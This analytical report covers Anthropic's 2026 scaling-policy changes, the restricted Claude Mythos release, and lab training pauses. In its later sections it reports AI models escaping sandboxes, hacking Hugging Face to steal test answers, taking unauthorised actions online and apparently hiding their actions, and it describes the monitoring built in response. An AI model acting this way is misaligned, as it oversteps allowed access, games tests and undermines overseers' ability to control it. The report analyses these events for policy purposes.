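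Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many people took the promise as firm.

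Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise on 24 February. Anthropic kept some commitments that apply whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining its current protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. But it turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and promised to follow them only in certain situations.

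According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with a high level of safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't match it. Now it starts with a lower level and raises it only if competitors raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

### Three situations with different duties

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which competitors affect what Anthropic must do:

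| Situation | What must be true | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are safe | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own highly capable models are at least as safe as theirs |
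| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first row is the lead clause. The second row could also produce a long delay, but it applies only if *all* the relevant competitors are safe. If OpenAI and Google both had excellent safeguards and a third developer had none, Anthropic would have no duty to delay under that row.

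These duties are minimums. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It added to the appendix that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in situations the table doesn't cover. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause on general releases, but a pause like this doesn't show that the lead clause was in force, since Anthropic can also pause when the clause doesn't apply.

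### The conditions of the lead clause

"Highly capable" has a narrow meaning, which is tied to how much AI speeds up AI research. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
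- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the quickest sustained progress it saw before AI gave such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress.

"Twice as fast" is a demanding standard. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold increase overall. Fitting two normal years into one would require an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity probably wouldn't be enough, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

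Under this definition, a model that could help a team design a new biological weapon doesn't count as highly capable unless it also meets the research threshold. Other parts of the policy cover biological weapons, but the lead clause doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay such a model, however far ahead the company is.

For the policy to require a delay, Anthropic must also have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". This evidence is hard to get while rivals keep their unreleased models hidden, and Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgment. Doubt about rivals therefore counts against delaying. A stricter rule would have made Anthropic delay unless it had clear evidence that a rival was about to catch up.

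If both conditions hold, Anthropic needs a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptably low. For highly capable models, the safety case must show that using or stealing the model wouldn't make even a team backed by a major state much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The same applies to employees with the highest access, including the chief executive. Anthropic must also show that training hasn't given the model dangerous goals, or that the model is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Since AI may have done much of the research behind the safety case, Anthropic recommends checking whether the AI manipulated the evidence.

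Anthropic must delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy doesn't define "significant" or "soon" in months. Anthropic needs clear evidence about competitors to start a delay, but it can't end one just because that evidence has become less clear, if it still believes it has a significant lead.

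The lead clause has the same wording in versions 3.0 and 3.4, but two changes to the definition of "highly capable" affect when it applies. In April, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is twice the overall progress, not twice the productivity of researchers. In July, it added that the threshold isn't met if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors are slowing progress by as much. Version 3.4 was still current on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December 2026.

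### A three-month lead and a five-month problem

Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model on 1 January. It has clear evidence that its closest rival won't have one until 1 April, and it finds a safety problem that will take five months to fix.

The clause might never apply. If Anthropic thinks a rival three months away will arrive "soon", it has no duty to delay. It would have to halt development only if it decided that three months is not "soon" and that the problem is serious enough to require a halt.

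After two months, the rival is one month away and the fix needs three more months. Anthropic must keep waiting if it still believes one month is a significant lead, and may resume if it doesn't. The clause has no exception for work that will take longer than the lead will last, so Anthropic can't resume for that reason alone.

After four months, the rival has had its own highly capable model for a month. Anthropic has lost its lead, so the lead clause no longer requires a delay, although the fix is a month from completion. What Anthropic must do now depends on how safe its rivals are:

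- If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show that its risks are contained, it must wait until it matches them, which probably means finishing the fix.
- If even one of them can't show this, or keeps its safety work secret, Anthropic may resume with the problem unsolved.

Anthropic therefore has to wait only if its rival is careful. If it waited even though its rival was careless, it would fall behind. For example, if the rival's model doubles the pace of its research from 1 April, the rival will have made four months' worth of ordinary progress by 1 June, while Anthropic will have made none.

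The result is different if only the release has to wait. Suppose the problem is that users can get around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic can safely keep using the model for its own research. On 1 May, the rival has a model as good as Anthropic's January one, but Anthropic has spent four months improving on it and may still be three months ahead. The clause could then require Anthropic to hold back the release for the full five months. If the problem is that the model may have dangerous goals, internal use is dangerous too, so Anthropic has to halt development and loses its lead during the halt. The clause is therefore weaker when a problem is serious enough to stop development than when Anthropic can continue its research during the delay.

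Five months may also be optimistic. For highly capable models, Anthropic recommends security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. According to Williams and Freund, that would protect a model's parameters from theft by state-level attackers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, saw no plausible way to withstand attacks from state-backed programmes within about two years unless the company paused, possibly for years, or took measures that would slow it as much. If he is right, a delay under the lead clause would almost always end because the company had lost its lead before the safety case was ready.

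### Who decides that the lead is gone

Under Anthropic's policy, the company has a lead as long as "we" believe it does, and in practice "we" mostly means two people. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy as a result. The officer also makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy. The policy assigns no one else to measure the lead.

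The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, are normally told about these decisions afterwards. But they must explicitly approve a decision to go ahead if it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create. Anthropic would probably make that argument after four months in the example, so it would need approval from both the board and the trust before going ahead. It would also have to publish a comparison of its abilities and safeguards with those of its competitors.

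Other people could object to the decision but not overrule it. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports and can file complaints anonymously. If a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk, an outside expert must review the full report. Anthropic asks the expert for comments within 30 days. The policy does not require Anthropic to announce separately when the lead clause starts or stops applying.

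The board can also amend the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic may publish the new version as late as the day it takes effect. A company that was clearly ahead and wanted to avoid being bound by the clause could therefore rewrite it, but it would have to publish the change.

### Whether the clause applied in late 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the filing with earlier drafts and with the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier. Anthropic said in that report that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic based the later one on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models.

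This was probably enough to meet the first condition of the lead clause if the future models are coming soon, since the clause covers highly capable models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But Anthropic didn't say which models it meant or when it expected them. It said only that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

The second condition is more doubtful. Benchmark estimates for early November put OpenAI about two and a half months behind Anthropic. If OpenAI reaches the threshold that long after Anthropic does, Anthropic would find it hard to claim clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon. The clause therefore probably didn't require a delay in November, even though Anthropic was ahead and had declared the threshold met.

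The threshold is also hard to measure. In August, Anthropic had reported that its leading indicators showed progress speeding up by less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in its investigation, interpreted its findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

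This uncertainty alone can use up a lead. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. If it takes two months to recognise that a model is highly capable, only one month of a three-month lead remains when the clause starts to apply.

### Anthropic's case for depending on rivals

Anthropic's main justification is a collective-action problem. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation hadn't yet arisen, but was likely enough that it wanted to prepare.

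Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that models crossing its thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also said that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, since RAND describes its top security level as "currently not possible".

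Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change in more detail, speaking for himself rather than for Anthropic. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He says the aims were to make companies work harder on safeguards, try out practices that could become regulation, and build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. METR's original proposal already let a company continue if its rivals' development was too dangerous, provided it openly admitted that its own was no longer safe.

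Karnofsky thinks such rules work when the target is difficult but achievable. The requirement to resist jailbreaks pushed researchers to build better filters and got many departments to cooperate. The next level of safeguards was so demanding and vague that staff could only try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was far away. A threat to pause may therefore produce little extra safety work if nobody believes they can finish it in time.

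Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would persuade anyone. In May 2025 the company turned on stronger protections because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects a long period of such uncertainty, in which a company that paused would seem to be raising a false alarm. He accepts that pausing alone as a warning might someday be the best choice, but doesn't want to promise it in advance.

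His argument is weakest for a company that is far ahead. He partly concedes this, since he doesn't think it totally implausible that a few developers well ahead of the rest could slow AI development somewhat. If Anthropic had such a lead, no careless rival would be about to overtake it, so the collective-action argument would give it little reason not to wait. The lead clause fits this reasoning because it requires a delay only when waiting wouldn't put a rival in front.

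### Does the rule give way when the risk is greatest?

The main objection to the lead clause is that Anthropic's duty to delay ends when a rival catches up, unless all its competitors are demonstrably safe. At that point there are two highly capable models instead of one, each company has less time to test, and both have more reason to hurry. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader's caution shrinks with its lead and disappears in a tie.

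Anthropic could reply that waiting would achieve little by then, because the danger from the rival's model already exists. Whether this is a good reply depends on the kind of danger. If terrorists can get the same help from either model, withholding one hardly protects anyone. But if each model might independently escape human control, the second adds a good deal of risk. To take invented numbers, if each model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 10% if Anthropic keeps waiting and 19% (1 − 0.9²) if it goes ahead too. For dangers of this kind, the collective-action argument has to rest on what Anthropic would do with its position at the frontier, such as better safety research.

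Williams and Freund think dropping the old promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have drawn criticism from the public and perhaps attention from regulators, while keeping it would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. If Anthropic reports that risks are too high but carries on anyway, the report won't have the same effect. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. On balance they still prefer the new policy, partly because they never expected Anthropic to pause and think it is better for the company to be honest about that.

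Mowshowitz (2026) is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy is designed above all to be flexible. Later, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he concludes from the company's investor filing that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own.

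The timing supports the critics to some extent. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the next research threshold under the old rules, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and required the equivalent argument only in the situations involving competitors. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so Opus 4.6 probably didn't cause it. Still, Anthropic rewrote a commitment as the threshold drew near, and it may do so again.

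Williams and Freund note that a company facing a costly pause has a reason not to admit that its model has crossed the threshold that triggers it. The new rules only partly fix this fault in the old ones. Under the lead clause, a company that is clearly ahead still takes on a duty to delay when it declares a model highly capable. The temptation to withhold that declaration should be weaker now because the duty ends when rivals catch up, but that also makes the duty less useful.

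More may change soon, as Anthropic is working on policy proposals about the pace of AI research and the release of dangerous models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Its choices matter beyond the company because 11 others have adopted safety frameworks since its first one. If they all copied the lead clause, only a developer with a clear lead would have to delay, and two evenly matched companies could both go ahead with unsafe models without breaking it.

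## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale, largely because the model was too good at hacking. It had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

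Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists who got the model instead. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could do the same. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected other developers to have similar models before long and wanted defenders to have a head start.

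Anthropic used its lead mainly to let other people repair their software, whereas OpenAI had used its six months with GPT-4 mainly to test and improve the model. A developer with a lead loses less by waiting. The lead also makes waiting useful for repairs, because attackers can't yet get an equally good model elsewhere.

### What the tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model solved expert-level hacking exercises 73% of the time. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged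 16. But the network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that it could break into a well-protected company.

In its *System Card* (2026), which covers other dangers, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. Biologists found the model good at combining published knowledge but poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. It was Anthropic's best-behaved model so far by nearly every measure, but its skill at hacking made its rare failures more worrying. Early versions sometimes acted recklessly to finish difficult tasks, and in a few cases seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic judged the risk from such misbehaviour to be very low, but higher than for earlier models.

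Anthropic also admitted that, late in its evaluation, it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. A shorter evaluation might have missed them, which is some evidence that better testing takes time.

Anthropic withheld the model voluntarily. Its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it to, and the lead clause didn't apply because Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't compress two years of AI progress into one. Nothing in the policy would oblige Anthropic to withhold its next model either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) finds it odd that the company's risk reports still don't count cyberattacks among their core dangers.

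### How far ahead Anthropic was

Estimates of Anthropic's lead from the spring of 2026 differ widely. OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*. But 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI was seeing "similar results" with its own coding model. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought open-weight models would take about six months to catch up at finding bugs. In May, Dario Amodei estimated that Chinese developers would take six to 12 months to match Mythos, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*.

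The best measurement of Anthropic's lead came two months after the announcement, when Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was about three months ahead. The difference gives Anthropic a lead of about four months, but this figure is rough because the 90% ranges are three to 13 months for Mythos Preview and one to five for GPT-5.5.

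Anthropic gave testers two versions of Mythos Preview. The earlier one was about as good as GPT-5.5, which is partly why some people thought Anthropic had no lead. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos each took over a simulated network in three of ten attempts. The newer version, which Anthropic's partners received, did so in six of ten and also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before.

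Anthropic's lead was clearest in turning known flaws into working attacks. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In April and May, 21 large organisations recorded far more serious flaws than in 2025, with the May figure 262% above the earlier level. But Epoch AI points out that Anthropic was paying for a great deal of searching, and that an older model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

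*Over eight months of progress in two* uses Anthropic's own capability index, on which Mythos Preview scored about eight points above Opus 4.6, released two months before. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Anthropic believed the gain did not come from AI speeding up its research, though it was less confident of this than it had been for earlier models.

OpenAI probably caught up with the April version of Mythos Preview by about August. At the trend's pace, a four-month gap would have closed by then. Axios also reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Chinese developers took longer, and in October Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was still slightly below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's hacking index, and so further below Mythos Preview.

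### The wide release in June

On 28 May, Anthropic said that "swift progress" on safeguards would let it release Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement, without waiting for its rivals to catch up.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers checked each request. If a request involved hacking, biology, chemistry or an apparent attempt at distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Existing partners could use Mythos 5, which had no such block on hacking. Anthropic also began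 keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' data, to investigate attacks.

The public therefore got most of the model's abilities in June, but not the hacking skills that had made Anthropic withhold it. As long as the safeguards held, the defenders' head start could continue until someone else released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. But AISI made progress towards one in what Anthropic called "a brief initial testing window". AISI might have found one with more time, which is a reason to think a longer delay would have had some value.

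Anthropic said it was making the release because its safeguards were now good enough, and didn't cite rivals' progress. But it was clearly in a hurry. It wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Competition may explain the hurry, and so may the wish to start selling an expensive product. In the race models, a developer gains speed by giving up safety, whereas Anthropic gained some by making its model less useful, since a crude filter that blocks many harmless requests takes less time to build than a precise one.

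Anthropic did mention rivals three days later, when the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. To comply, Anthropic turned them off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same, which is an argument from marginal risk. This is compatible with what it said in April, because finding simple flaws is much easier than what made Mythos unusual.

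Fortune (2026) reported that access returned on 1 July, after the government lifted its controls. The April announcement had helped prompt the government to intervene, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If so, being open about the danger may have cost Anthropic nearly three weeks' sales of its best model.

### What Anthropic's staff kept using

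Anthropic's staff had these models well before the public, if the public got them at all:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Early Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April (announced) | Mythos Preview | Staff and selected organisations |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Staff and selected organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Everyone |
| By August | Model 2 | Staff |

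Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from widespread internal use for 24 hours while it ran its first check of whether a model might damage its systems. The public waited another 15 weeks for a model of this class. Meanwhile, Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data. According to a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, staff often gave it more access and less supervision than earlier models.

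If the model made Anthropic's research 20% faster (a hypothetical figure), the company would have made 18 weeks of progress in those 15 weeks. Google had access as a partner, but only for cybersecurity, so it couldn't use the model to speed up its own AI research. Restricting the release may therefore have lengthened Anthropic's technical lead.

The internal use also drew criticism. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that Anthropic's policy may have required it to publish an account of the risks within 30 days of some internal deployments. Anthropic published its system card after 42 days.

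Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 at all. In its August risk report, the company described the model as a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. It was only about a month ahead on Anthropic's general index, so its advantage seems to be greatest in the work that produces the next model.

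Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory models it routinely trains without intending to release. On that account, withholding Model 2 isn't an example of caution. Mowshowitz suggests several other good reasons to keep it internal: it may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to rivals. An analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first if other companies slowed down and it didn't pause internally. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, but it didn't slow development broadly.

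### Caution or self-interest?

Several outside observers thought that Anthropic had used its lead well. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary to him. thezvi's *Claude Mythos* compared it with OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI had acted on a vague fear, whereas Anthropic faced a specific danger. *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a Platformer column by a writer whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argued that this was the company's founding idea in practice, because a careful developer had encountered a dangerous ability first and could lead the response.

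Others suspected that Anthropic simply lacked the computing power to serve the model to everyone. Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* concludes that both capacity and safety played a part. Capacity was tight by June, when Anthropic planned to drop Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed. Project Glasswing also needed far less computing than a general release. At Anthropic's later price of $25 per million input tokens (a token is roughly a word), $100 million buys about four trillion tokens. By comparison, Meta's employees had recently used more than 60 trillion tokens in a month, according to Platformer.

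But Anthropic limited the model to cybersecurity and gave away much of the usage, which a shortage of computing power doesn't explain. A company that was only short of chips could have sold access to the highest bidders for any purpose. Anthropic said the decision was "largely due to" the model's hacking skills, so capacity may have been a secondary reason.

Sceptics also thought that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger for publicity. AISI's tests and Epoch AI's analysis are good evidence against this, at least for the model's ability to turn flaws into attacks. Anthropic surely gained attention from calling its model dangerous, but that doesn't make the claim false. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* asks why the company released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and points to its economic incentives. Anthropic says the new safeguards allowed it to release Fable.

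Another worry is that a restricted release gives a few companies too much power. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues against ever-tighter limits on access. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Platformer, observed that a private company now had powerful ways to attack almost every well-known piece of software. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. In October it opened a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals, but it still decides who qualifies.

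Anthropic's lead seems to have limited what it lost by delaying general release. It gave up nine weeks of general sales, but it could keep selling its Opus models, and when Fable 5 came out, it was still ahead of competitors on nearly every benchmark Anthropic reported. If a stronger rival model had been on the market in April, the same delay would probably have lost Anthropic more customers and protected fewer people. But much of what Anthropic did was also in its commercial interest. The clearest sign of caution would have been to give up something that helped it stay ahead, such as its staff's use of the model, but it withheld the model from them only once, for a day.

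## Training pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public in the spring of 2026, but its staff kept using the model and its research continued. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training. OpenAI did so twice, in the summer and in September. Anthropic did so in the summer, and in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off its next large training run until January.

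The slowdowns affected two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Accidents are more likely during reinforcement learning because capable models often have access to tools and networks then.

### OpenAI's first pause, July and August

In July, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, escaped from an isolated environment during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

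OpenAI described its response to the incident on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The pause probably began in July, because around the end of that month Axios reported Sam Altman saying that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training.

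OpenAI had a second reason to slow down on 6 August, when it concluded that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing any work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing development at this threshold.

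Smaller training runs and product work continued under the new rules. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), and some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

During the pause, OpenAI's engineers isolated risky work from the internet and other internal systems. They also extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. The monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must stop the activity.

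Astra behaved much better than Sol in OpenAI's tests. One test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, gave the models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for Sol. But the pause can't take all the credit, because OpenAI says that some of the improvement came from long-running alignment research, including changes made during pretraining. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.)

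### What the first pause cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

The monitoring may eventually delay training more than the two-week pause did. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers (running a model rather than updating its parameters). If monitored inference made up half of a training run's computing, monitoring would add 10% to the whole run. A company with a fixed supply of chips would then need 22 weeks for a run that used to take 20, losing two weeks on every such run.

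OpenAI probably wasn't clearly ahead when it paused. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had been in use since June, although Astra may have been just as good by August. In its announcement, OpenAI gave only safety reasons for the pause and didn't mention how far ahead or behind its rivals were.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, seemed to be continuing its work. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic said on 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, that it wouldn't have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

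### Anthropic's halts in the summer

Around 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. It had also stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own hacking tests.

The trigger was three incidents that Anthropic had disclosed in July. Its models gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after someone accidentally left the models connected to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was meant to have internet access.

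Anthropic told Axios that it used the pause to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated environments. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the new monitor blocks apparent escape attempts and alerts a person. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. By September most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some risky environments were still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring.

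The main known loss was staff time. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped building new features. It also gave some pretraining researchers security work. Each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its previous work.

According to Nolan, these moves began in April, three months before Anthropic disclosed the July incidents, so those incidents can't explain all of the security work. Anthropic also announced Mythos Preview in April, when it was about four months ahead of OpenAI in hacking ability. The model's abilities are a more likely reason for the early work, and Anthropic's lead may have made it easier to spare the engineers.

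Anthropic's statement of 14 August doesn't strictly contradict the disclosure, since the company had stopped only some of its training. But OpenAI's managers would have had good reason to think that their main rival wasn't slowing down at all. The two companies' pauses may even have overlapped without either knowing how much the other had stopped, and a secret pause can't reassure a rival that it could also slow down without falling behind.

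### OpenAI's second pause, 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got around the limits on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most advanced models, and also stopped internal work in which those models use tools. ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies use OpenAI's models kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

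OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, a few hours after saying it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. The escape on 20 September was the immediate trigger, but those incidents added to the pressure on OpenAI, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects them to the pause. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

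OpenAI noticed the escape much faster than it had noticed the July attack. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. In July, the victim had found the intrusion days before OpenAI understood what had happened. The two incidents weren't equally complicated, which limits the comparison, but the faster detection suggests that the summer's safety work had been useful. Better monitoring still didn't stop the model from escaping.

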